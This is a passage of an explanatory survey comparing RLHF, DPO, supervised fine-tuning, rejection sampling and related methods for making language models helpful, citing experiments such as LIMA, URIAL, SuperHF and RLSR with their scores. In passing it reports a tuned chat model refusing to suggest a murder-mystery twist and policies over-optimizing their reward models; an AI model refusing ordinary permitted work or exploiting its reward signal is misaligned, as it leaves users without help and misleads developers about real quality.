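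Without fresh data, the policy eventually overfitted to its reward model. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, so some of the apparent improvement was an artefact of that reward model.

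Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave excellent responses. Crowdworkers preferred the weekly retrained RLHF model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. A model that imitated the writers perfectly would win 50% of the time, so crowdworkers judged the RLHF model to be slightly better than a perfect imitator. Bai and colleagues urge caution because the test may not represent real tasks and nobody was trying to expose the model's weaknesses.

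Anthropic's benchmark results differ from OpenAI's. Small models lost accuracy after RLHF, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. Anthropic achieved this without mixing in pretraining text. RLHF therefore does not always cause the damage OpenAI saw, but the two companies' models, data and benchmarks differed too much to identify the cause.

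The experiment also shows that results depend heavily on the question raters answer. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for harmlessness, in which workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, because refusing is often the safest response and the least helpful one. Training on both kinds gave a model that was still very helpful and much less harmful. Win rates from studies that ask for an overall preference mix helpfulness and harmlessness in unknown proportions.

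### Newer models at each stage

These results come from very old models. Base models have since learned from far more text, including many conversations with AI assistants, and supervised fine-tuning may now use millions of examples instead of 13,000. Preference training could therefore improve helpfulness less than it did in these experiments.

In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) report scores for three small open models at each stage of training. They gave the base models supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO, SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO that needs no reference model) or their own method, SLIME. All three methods learn from fixed comparisons without reinforcement learning. The first number in each cell below is from MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades answers out of ten. The second is from Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, here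 Google's own assistant version of Gemma 3 4B.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.01 / – | 5.95 / – | 3.86 / – |
| Supervised | 4.56 / 7.5 | 5.40 / 32.1 | 4.71 / 7.6 |
| Then DPO | 4.92 / 11.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.15 / 11.8 |
| Then SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 |
| Then SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7 | 5.93 / 39.8 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of Llama's improvement over its almost useless base model, and DPO added a little more. Qwen's "base" model already had some training in following instructions. Further supervised fine-tuning made it worse on MT-Bench, and no method applied afterwards quite restored its original score.

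DPO beat the supervised model in five of the six comparisons, but SimPO fell below it in three. On Gemma, SimPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 7.6 to 0.7. Afanasyev and Iov blame a flaw it shares with DPO: training can make even the chosen response less probable. SLIME guards against this partly by adding next-token prediction on the chosen response. Without that term, its MT-Bench score on Gemma fell from 6.15 to 5.21. Afanasyev and Iov, like OpenAI in 2022, got their best results by combining preferences with next-token prediction.

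The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. The two stages again used unequal amounts of data, with twice as many examples in the preference stage as in the supervised stage. Afanasyev and Iov also tested different settings for SLIME on the same two benchmarks but used one fixed setting each for DPO and SimPO, so a better-tuned SimPO might not have collapsed. Both benchmarks use an AI judge, whose preferences may not match what people find helpful.

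*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, September 2026) used human judges to assess an unusual kind of helpfulness, which was answering questions in line with principles drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts prepared some 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 comparisons in Arabic and English. The researchers added these to a much larger general training set and trained three versions of a four-billion-parameter model. One had none of the new data, one had the demonstrations, and one had both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

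Three senior experts then judged responses to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each response. They could also call a tie or reject both.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data vs. demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| No new data vs. both | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Demonstrations vs. both | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

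The demonstrations made a big difference, even though they were only about one in a thousand of the supervised examples. The model also trained on comparisons led the one trained only on demonstrations by 28.0% to 20.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant when Sencar and colleagues counted each question once, by majority vote (p = .166). Each of these models beat the original in 78% of judgements, excluding ties and cases where both answers failed, so that test shows no extra benefit from the comparisons.

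On the last pair of models, the experts agreed with one another barely more often than chance, scoring 0.036 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so much noise, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If 60 of the 150 questions had a clear winner and the model trained on both kinds of data truly had a 57% chance of winning each one, in line with the experts' individual choices, a test of this kind would reach significance only about 30% of the time.

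There are also reasons to expect a small effect here. In 91% of the comparisons, the preferred response was written by an expert, and the model had already trained on such responses in the supervised stage, so the comparisons mostly added information about which answers to avoid. The comparisons also made up less than 3% of the preference data.

The main obstacle to using this result as evidence about RLHF is that all three models, including the one Sencar and colleagues call "SFT-Only", went through a full stage of DPO on about 190,000 general comparisons. The study tested whether a few thousand specialised comparisons improve a model that already has preference training. It included no model without preference training, so it cannot show how much that training adds to a modern supervised model.

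## How far supervised examples go without scores

Raters preferred InstructGPT to a supervised model nearly three times out of four. But that supervised model started from GPT-3 and learned from demonstrations that contractors wrote. Several research groups have argued that a stronger base model with better examples might gain little from scores, and some of them used only a handful of examples.

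### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

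A base model has learned from exam papers, forum arguments and expert answers, and it can continue any of them. If the hypothesis is right, later training only has to make it always answer like a patient expert, and a small set of examples should be enough.

The hypothesis fits the theory of RLHF, because the ideal solution to the RLHF objective also only reweights responses that the reference model could already give. The disagreement is about how much data, and what kind, it takes to pick out the good responses.

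### A thousand examples

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples with the ordinary next-token loss. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants from early 2023 on 300 prompts, choosing the better response or saying that neither was significantly better.

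| Opponent | LIMA preferred or tied | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 35% |

The first column is easy to misread because it counts every tie in LIMA's favour. If a quarter of the comparisons with GPT-4 were ties, LIMA won 18% of all the comparisons, and GPT-4 won or tied 82%. Workers preferred Bard's response more often than LIMA's, even though LIMA's figure against Bard is 58%.

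DaVinci003 is the most relevant comparison because OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, and LIMA still beat it. But the two were built on different base models, so the result doesn't show whether 1,000 examples can replace RLHF. Testing that would require applying RLHF to the same LLaMA model, which the study did not do. The study does show that a good base model trained on a small set of careful examples could beat a recent commercial model trained with RLHF.

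The test was also fairly favorable to the model. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and other members wrote some of the training examples. The two groups had significant contact beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this gave them some shared assumptions.

LIMA was weaker in conversation. None of its training examples had more than one turn, and in 6 of 10 live conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 example conversations and retrained it. The share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples can hardly have taught a model to converse from nothing, so this is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis.

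LIMA used human judgements of whole responses, even though it had no reward model. From Stack Exchange, the researchers took highly rated questions and the top answer to each, if it scored at least 10. They chose the Reddit stories from among the most upvoted. Votes therefore helped select 550 of the 1,000 examples. When the researchers trained smaller models on Stack Exchange answers with and without their filters, ChatGPT rated the filtered version's responses about half a point higher on a six-point scale. The filters also removed answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, so the improvement can't be attributed to the votes alone. Training on up to 16 times as much filtered data made no difference to the ratings.

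As at OpenAI, held-out loss got worse during training while responses got better, so the researchers again relied on human judgement to choose the final version, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and left the base model's parameters alone. In their method, URIAL, the software puts some general instructions and three worked examples in front of every request, 1,011 tokens in all. AI judges graded the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the averages:

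| Base model | Prompted with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The prompted model won in two of three cases, including one against RLHF. Meta had made its chat models cautious, which may explain some of this. The 70-billion-parameter model, for example, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need training, and they don't recommend replacing it with prompts everywhere.

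In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran a wider test, with less favourable results. They compared nine prompted base models with their developers' tuned versions on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn tasks. The prompted base model had the lower average score in every comparison. The two smallest gaps were for Llama 2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, both from the original study. The largest was for GPT-4, where the prompted base model scored 6.50 and the tuned one 8.99. If stronger base models needed less tuning, GPT-4's gap should have been among the smallest.

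Much of GPT-4's gap came from the second turn, where the base model scored 5.04 and the tuned one 9.03. URIAL's examples all have a single turn. Two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.71, still below the tuned version's 7.73. These results favour tuning in general but don't isolate the effect of scores, because developers had usually put the tuned models through both supervised and preference training.

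Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from how the software chose tokens. With no examples, a later Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 on the first turn when the software always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With URIAL's examples, it scored 7.00. The tuned version did about equally well however the software chose tokens, because training had already moved probability away from bad continuations.

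The researchers got closer to the tuned models by searching for better examples. They tried candidates one at a time and kept those that most improved the MT-Bench score. With six examples, Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.81. This method changes no parameters, but it uses scores for whole responses, and those scores come from the same benchmark that measures the result.

Those six examples also conveyed more than a format. When the researchers replaced each answer with an answer to a different question of the same type, the style stayed appropriate but the score fell to 5.49, below the 6.25 achieved with no examples.

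### Small changes to tokens

Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning changes the choice of tokens. They took responses from Llama 2 7B Chat and, at each position, gave the base model the request and the response so far. In 77.7% of positions, the chat model's token was the base model's most probable next token, and in 92.2% it was among the base model's top three. The differences were mostly words that set the style, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and words used in refusals. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

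This is good evidence that a chat model gets most of its knowledge from its base model. But the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written, so the result doesn't show that tuning makes little difference to the response. In a 200-token response, the two would disagree about the best token at around 45 positions. If disagreements were spread evenly, the base model writing alone would match the chat model's first ten tokens only 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). Disagreements are actually most common near the start, where they most affect the direction of the answer.

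A single token can also determine whether a response is useful. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. Llama 2 Chat correctly gives the total as $694. Its base model would have written 8 instead of 6 as the first digit. A count of changed tokens treats this change the same as one from "Hi" to "Hello".

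The pastry question comes from an experiment that tried to separate style from everything else. Chen and colleagues kept the base model's internal layers fixed and retrained only the final layer, which produces the token probabilities, to match the chat model's probabilities. This could change which words the model was likely to produce, but not how the earlier layers processed the text. They counted whatever the new layer recovered as superficial.

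| Test | Base model | With new final layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K), 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new layer recovered 58% of the gain in maths, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, and all of the gain on tests of toxic and harmful responses. On the pastry question, it set out the steps as neatly as the chat model did but gave the wrong total, $894.

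So a large part of what tuning adds is shallow in this sense, though in these tests a substantial part isn't. The experiment can't show whether Meta needed preference data to produce the tuned model, because the new layer learned from a model that already had RLHF. It measures how much of that model's tuned behavior fits into one layer.

Lambert objects to the word "superficial". In an appendix called "Beyond 'Just Style'", he argues that the style of information can't be neatly separated from its content. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One response tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another suggests one quick run-through, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and then resting. The advice is much the same, but the second version is easier for a frightened person to follow.

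Lambert also compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B answered "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The supervised version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The DPO version gave similar information at greater length, with headings and numbered points. It explained that the system learns from comparisons between pairs, which the supervised version had mentioned only in a list. It also added long, generic lists of applications and challenges. I think the explanation of comparisons makes the answer more helpful, but the lists mostly make it longer.

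### How little information is enough

The argument so far has relied on the word "superficial", which is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes it measurable. The paper defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, when the program can use the base model without the model counting towards its length. If a very short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model.

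Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones and measured their lengths. Each program contained a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra parameters. The researchers used the base model to compress any text in the program. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and a one-in-a-thousand token takes about ten. This is the next-token loss in different units. Text that the model expects therefore takes very few bits to store.

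The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without a program, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The same OLMo 3 model scored 78.4% with a program about the size of a small image file, and much longer programs did little better.

The newer definition partly answers an objection from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned several families of open models, found that performance kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Under the newer definition, a few hundred bytes can produce most of the improvement even if the last few points take far more data. The tests also differed, since LIMA's scores stopped rising with more data when ChatGPT graded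 helpfulness, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used benchmarks with objective answers. A model may therefore learn the manner of an assistant from a few examples and still need many more to reason well.

The main limitation for the question of scores is that Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A safe's combination may have only six digits, but someone who doesn't know it has a million possibilities to try. Human comparisons are one way to search for the right adjustment, and the search may need a great deal of data even if the adjustment is small. The study also used only tasks that a program can grade, so the 4,358-bit figure doesn't show how many bits it takes to write a letter that people like.

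Full post-training, meaning everything developers do after pretraining, made good performance much easier to reach. The smaller OLMo 3 base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. This may be partly because the developers had included training data for the same maths benchmark.

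Lambert similarly thinks that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, but he thinks it can draw out far more than a thousand examples can. The Allen Institute raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48, mainly by improving its post-training. Lambert also expects this view to fit light training better than the large reinforcement learning runs behind current frontier models, which may do more than draw out existing abilities.

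### Letting scores choose the examples

Developers can combine scores with supervised training through rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own highest-scoring responses. If this works as well as PPO, the scores matter more than the reinforcement learning algorithm.

Lambert calls rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its highest-scoring responses, one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 Chat all used it, usually as one component or baseline among several. Successful versions have generated 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. The rule for selecting responses can also matter. In Lambert's example with five prompts, keeping the five highest scores overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another, while keeping the best response to each prompt covers all five.

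Repeated rounds of training on a model's best answers can take it well beyond its original examples. Suppose the model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, the reward model always ranks excellent answers highest, and the model learns to reproduce the selected answers exactly. With 16 attempts per prompt, the share of excellent answers rises to 15% after one round (1 − 0.99¹⁶) and 92% after two. Real reward models and real training are much less reliable, but the example shows how plain next-token prediction can improve a model when something other than the model selects the training text.

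*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this against PPO, using the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. At each step, the current model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest score. They added a KL penalty, in the opposite direction from the usual one, to discourage the model from dropping responses that the original would have given. Without the penalty, the model reached the highest rewards but gave very similar responses to different prompts.

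Starting from a supervised model, SuperHF reached higher scores than PPO on a reward model that neither had trained against. It was also much easier to get working. During the search for good settings, 85% of SuperHF runs increased the reward, compared with 15% of PPO runs, and 37% of PPO runs broke down altogether. Each SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run.

GPT-4's judgements of the responses are harder to interpret. SuperHF had the highest Elo score of eight models, but the results went in a circle. SuperHF beat Alpaca, a supervised model, which beat a model simply trained on about 49,500 responses people had preferred, which in turn beat SuperHF. Both PPO models did badly, which may mean they had over-optimized their reward model.

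The PPO baseline may also have been weak. Mukobi and colleagues spent months and hundreds of runs getting an open-source version to work acceptably, and a more experienced team might have got better results. By contrast, in the SLiC-HF experiment on Reddit summaries, raters chose summaries from a model trained on ranked pairs far more often than those from a model trained to copy only the top-ranked samples. A model that copies only the top-ranked samples misses what it could have learned from the losing ones.

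I think a reward model can provide much of its benefit without PPO. SuperHF is still very close to reinforcement learning, though, because the model keeps generating new responses and learning from their scores. Its success is evidence that developers can drop PPO, but not that they can also stop sampling new responses.

### Examples from preference-trained models

A supervised model can also benefit from scores indirectly, by training on examples written by a model that was trained with them. Alpaca had no preference training, but it learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had. In the SuperHF study, GPT-4 judged Alpaca competitive with the other models, and Alpaca did clearly better than them on safety tests. Mukobi and colleagues attribute this partly to its having copied a more capable and better aligned model. Copying doesn't guarantee a good result, though, as a 65-billion-parameter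 version of Alpaca trained on 52,000 such examples lost to LIMA, which was trained on only 1,000 examples.

Lin and colleagues borrowed in the same way for URIAL, which used only three examples. They had noticed that people often disliked the plain answers base models gave, even when the facts were right, and preferred ChatGPT's. So they rewrote their examples to resemble ChatGPT's responses, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. They also adapted their general instructions from those Meta supplied with Llama 2 Chat. They suspected that ChatGPT used lists so often because of its reward model. If they were right, OpenAI had used a large number of human comparisons to find a style people liked, and URIAL could then pass it on to a base model in about a thousand tokens.

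A developer who can copy a preference-trained assistant may need few comparisons of their own, at least until they want to do better than that assistant. Because the pretraining text of recent base models includes so much writing by such assistants, these models are a poor test of what next-token prediction can do alone.

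## Experiments on why the reward model and fresh samples help

Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF tends to work better than DPO, which trains the policy directly on the same human comparisons that RLHF uses to train its reward model. The difference is puzzling because processing data can lose information about where the data came from but never add any, a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. The reward model's scores therefore contain no human judgement beyond those comparisons, and sampling from the policy produces more text but no more human preferences.

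### Why the two routes should agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the reward model makes no difference. Their proof uses the fact that any policy can serve as a reward model, if its log probability for a response counts as the score:

score(y) = log π(y|x) = Σ log π(token | earlier tokens)

Suppose the reward models a developer could train are exactly the ones that policies can express in this way. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a policy to them. In the simplest version, with no reference model, reinforcement learning maximizes the average score plus a bonus for variety. The policy that does this gives each response a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. Since the score is log π, where π is the policy that direct training found, reinforcement learning produces π too.

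Suppose people choose response A over response B 75% of the time. The reward model learns a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, and reinforcement learning then makes A three times as probable as B. Direct training reaches the same ratio in one stage.

The theorem assumes that optimization is perfect and that reward models and policies can express the same scores. The version with a reference model also assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy. The theorem doesn't depend on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses. These assumptions are fairly close to normal practice, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy.

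### A controlled comparison

In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues tested them on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, using open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Both routes started from the same supervised model and used the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. Both also used DPO as the optimizer, so differences between DPO and PPO could not affect the result.

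The researchers used DPO to train one model directly on the human comparisons. They also trained a reward model on those comparisons and used it to score 25 summaries of each post, drawn from the supervised model. They then used DPO to train another model on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries, as if a person had chosen between them. The researchers drew these samples once, before training, whereas full RLHF keeps drawing new ones as the policy changes.

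GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts. Training with the reward model gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons.

Extra training can't explain the gap, because both models took the same number of steps. In a second test, one model trained twice on the human comparisons, while another trained on them once and then on its own samples, ranked by the reward model. The second model did better, so the reward model could improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons. The researchers had also tuned the direct route carefully and got better results from it than earlier papers had.

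Both models in this experiment learned from preference comparisons, so the 10 to 12 points measure what a reward model and new samples add to DPO. They don't measure how much better either model is than one trained only on demonstrations.

### Five incomplete explanations

Feedback may be more useful when it concerns text the model is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. With unlimited computation, a developer could find the best policy for that reward model without drawing any samples. But real developers have limited computation, and fresh samples may help them focus it on the responses that matter.

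DPO may also fail to keep the policy close to the reference model, since it only constrains responses that appear in the comparisons. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO helps, but in earlier studies it closed only part of the gap. SimPO has done well on several benchmarks without a reference model, although it did badly in Afanasyev and Iov's tests. In the Pythia experiment, the gap remained even though both routes used the same kind of regularization.

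Another possibility is that extra samples make the optimization easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku quicker to solve even if the original clues already determine the answer. The researchers tested this by adding prompts from the supervised training set, which nearly tripled the number of ranked pairs but hardly changed the win rate.

Training with a reward model helps even without varied data, so the gain does not depend on reward models being better than policies at learning from such data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. When the researchers replaced them with GPT-4o's choices between pairs of summaries from the supervised model alone, a further round of training with the reward model still improved a policy already trained with DPO.

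The same test also supports the value of fresh samples. When training started from the supervised model, the route through the reward model only matched the direct route. The direct route's comparisons now came from the model being trained, so new samples from that model added little. The reward model helped again once it scored samples from an improved policy. The evidence is not conclusive because GPT-4o both labelled the comparisons and judged the final summaries, which may have favoured the direct route.

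Finally, reward models may be better at judging unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of scorer on the same comparisons: an ordinary reward model, a policy's log probabilities, and the ratio of probabilities that DPO uses. The ordinary reward model was best at predicting comparisons left out of training, and DPO's ratio was worst. The ranking was the same when they used the scorers to pick the best of n summaries. These results show that reward models judge better, but don't explain why they do when they share a network and data with the policy.

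### A judge that is simpler than a writer

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation–verification gap, meaning that a good answer is harder to produce than to recognise. They illustrate it with a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than working out the right turn at every junction.

Similarly, a policy that writes one token at a time has to choose the first word before the rest of the summary exists, so its probability for that word must reflect how well the summaries that begin with it turn out. A reward model only scores finished summaries. Finding the best policy for a reward model requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, while computing scores from a policy takes only a logarithm. The policy is therefore harder to learn than the reward model, and DPO has to learn it directly.

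Under the theorem, both routes should still find the same solution if training is perfect. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Under this assumption, the first route learns a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple reward model. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but write worse summaries.

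Some of their evidence is indirect. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of n summaries about as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large network. They also tested two predictions of their theory:

| Task | Why the gap should close | Gain from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | It should not | 10 to 12 points |
| Two-word summaries | There is almost nothing to plan | About 1 point |
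| Summaries scored by overlap with a human summary | A judge would have to know the human summary, and could then copy it | None |

Both predictions came true, but each has a less interesting possible explanation. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the ratio between two words' probabilities to the tenth power. A word that was twice as likely as another then appears about 1,000 times as often. Samples can still differ where two words are almost equally likely, which happens at many points in a 50-token summary but very few in a two-word one. The best and worst of 25 two-word summaries may often have been identical, which would leave nothing to learn whichever explanation is true.

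In the overlap test, the reward model had to predict how closely a summary would match a text it couldn't see. It was probably bad at this, and a bad reward model shouldn't help under any of the explanations. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough comparisons, because the data would eventually determine the right policy by itself. The gap stayed constant over the range the researchers tested. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for it to close. If so, this prediction remains untested. They describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, which seems fair.

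### The same demonstrations turned into a score

An experiment that kept the human data fixed and moved from imitation to scores would test the comparison with next-token prediction more directly. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) came close to this in *RLSR*. They used ordinary demonstrations, but instead of training the model to predict them, they scored the model's own responses by their similarity to the demonstrations.

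The score comes from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, E, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a response y and a demonstration y\*, it is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

score = E(y) · E(y\*) / (‖E(y)‖ ‖E(y\*)‖)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Using "large" where the demonstration has "big" barely lowers the score, but naming Sydney instead of Canberra may also lower it very little.

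Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 100,000 examples from each of two collections, TULU and INFINITY. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses and reinforcement learning favoured those with higher scores. The table shows length-corrected win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed model. These results are for the smaller of their two embedding models.

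| Base model and examples | Supervised | RLSR | Supervised, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TULU | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TULU | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, TULU | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, INFINITY | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, INFINITY | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, INFINITY | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

RLSR beat supervised training in four of the six cases. Using both methods beat supervised training alone in all six, although those models also had more training. No one supplied new demonstrations or comparisons, so extra human data for this task can't explain the gains. But the embedding model brought in outside knowledge about which texts have similar meanings, which next-token prediction had no access to.

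RLSR also beat supervised training on 9 to 16 of 18 standard benchmarks, depending on the model and training examples. RLSR won many of these because supervised training made the model worse. With the Llama model and the TULU examples, RLSR scored strictly higher on 11 benchmarks, and on 8 of those the supervised model scored below the base model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the base model scored 65.4%, RLSR 65.0% and the supervised model 57.0%.

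Some of that damage may be due to the learning rate for supervised training, which Wang and colleagues set 30 times as high as the rate for RLSR on Llama and 10 times as high on Qwen.

RLSR failed most clearly on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Llama's base model scored 18.0%. Supervised training on TULU raised this to 58.4%, but RLSR raised it only to 20.6%. Qwen2.5 7B started at 42.0%, and there RLSR did nearly as well as supervised training, with 53.6% against 56.7%. A policy gradient would be expected to produce this difference, because Llama rarely obeyed such instructions to begin with, so there was little good behaviour to reinforce. Applying RLSR after supervised training gave Llama 62.7%, better than either method alone.

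### Unfamiliar prompts and lost variety

Users ask for things that aren't in the training data, so an assistant's helpfulness depends on how well its training carries over to new requests. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared how well supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-n sampling generalize in summarization and instruction following. They found that RLHF generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were much less varied.

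This is the most relevant generalization result for helpfulness, because the scores came from a model of preferences and the tasks were open-ended. Someone who asks for 20 café names will notice the loss of variety, but it matters less to someone who asks once how to dispute a bank charge and won't notice that the model would give everyone the same answer.

RLHF may not be responsible for all of the loss of variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* starts from the common observation that ChatGPT seems to know only a handful of jokes. It measures variety after each stage of training, separately for the model's next-token predictions and its complete outputs. Supervised and reward-based training affected these two differently, so researchers who use a single measure of diversity could blame the wrong stage.

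Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the gap between RLHF's performance on training data and on new data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data. Four times as much data would halve the bound on this gap. The proof assumes a simple linear reward model and data that cover all the relevant features of responses. The result gives some reason to expect RLHF to work on new prompts similar to those in training, but not to expect it to do better than supervised training.

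### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known claim about generalization comes from tasks with right and wrong answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic card game and on navigation through real streets, then changed the rules. In the card game, a jack might count as 10 during training and 11 in the test. Models trained with reinforcement learning also improved under the new rules, while supervised models did well only under the old ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed how the tasks looked.

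Reinforcement learning still depended on imitation here. The researchers applied it to models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, which they found was necessary to make the output format stable.

Shi, Han and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026). They trained two versions of each base model on the same mathematics problems. One was trained with supervised learning to predict a teacher model's worked solutions, and the other with reinforcement learning based on whether its final answers were correct. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and two tests of general knowledge.

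| | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B: MATH500 | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 4B: SciQ | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3 4B: CommonsenseQA | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: MATH500 | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: SciQ | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

On CommonsenseQA, the Qwen2.5 model learned nothing from reinforcement learning on mathematics but kept its existing ability, while supervised training destroyed most of that ability. The smaller model's score rose from 20.1% to 50.5%, which probably overstates how much it generalized. The test has five options per question, so the base model was performing at chance, probably because it had trouble giving its answers in the expected form.

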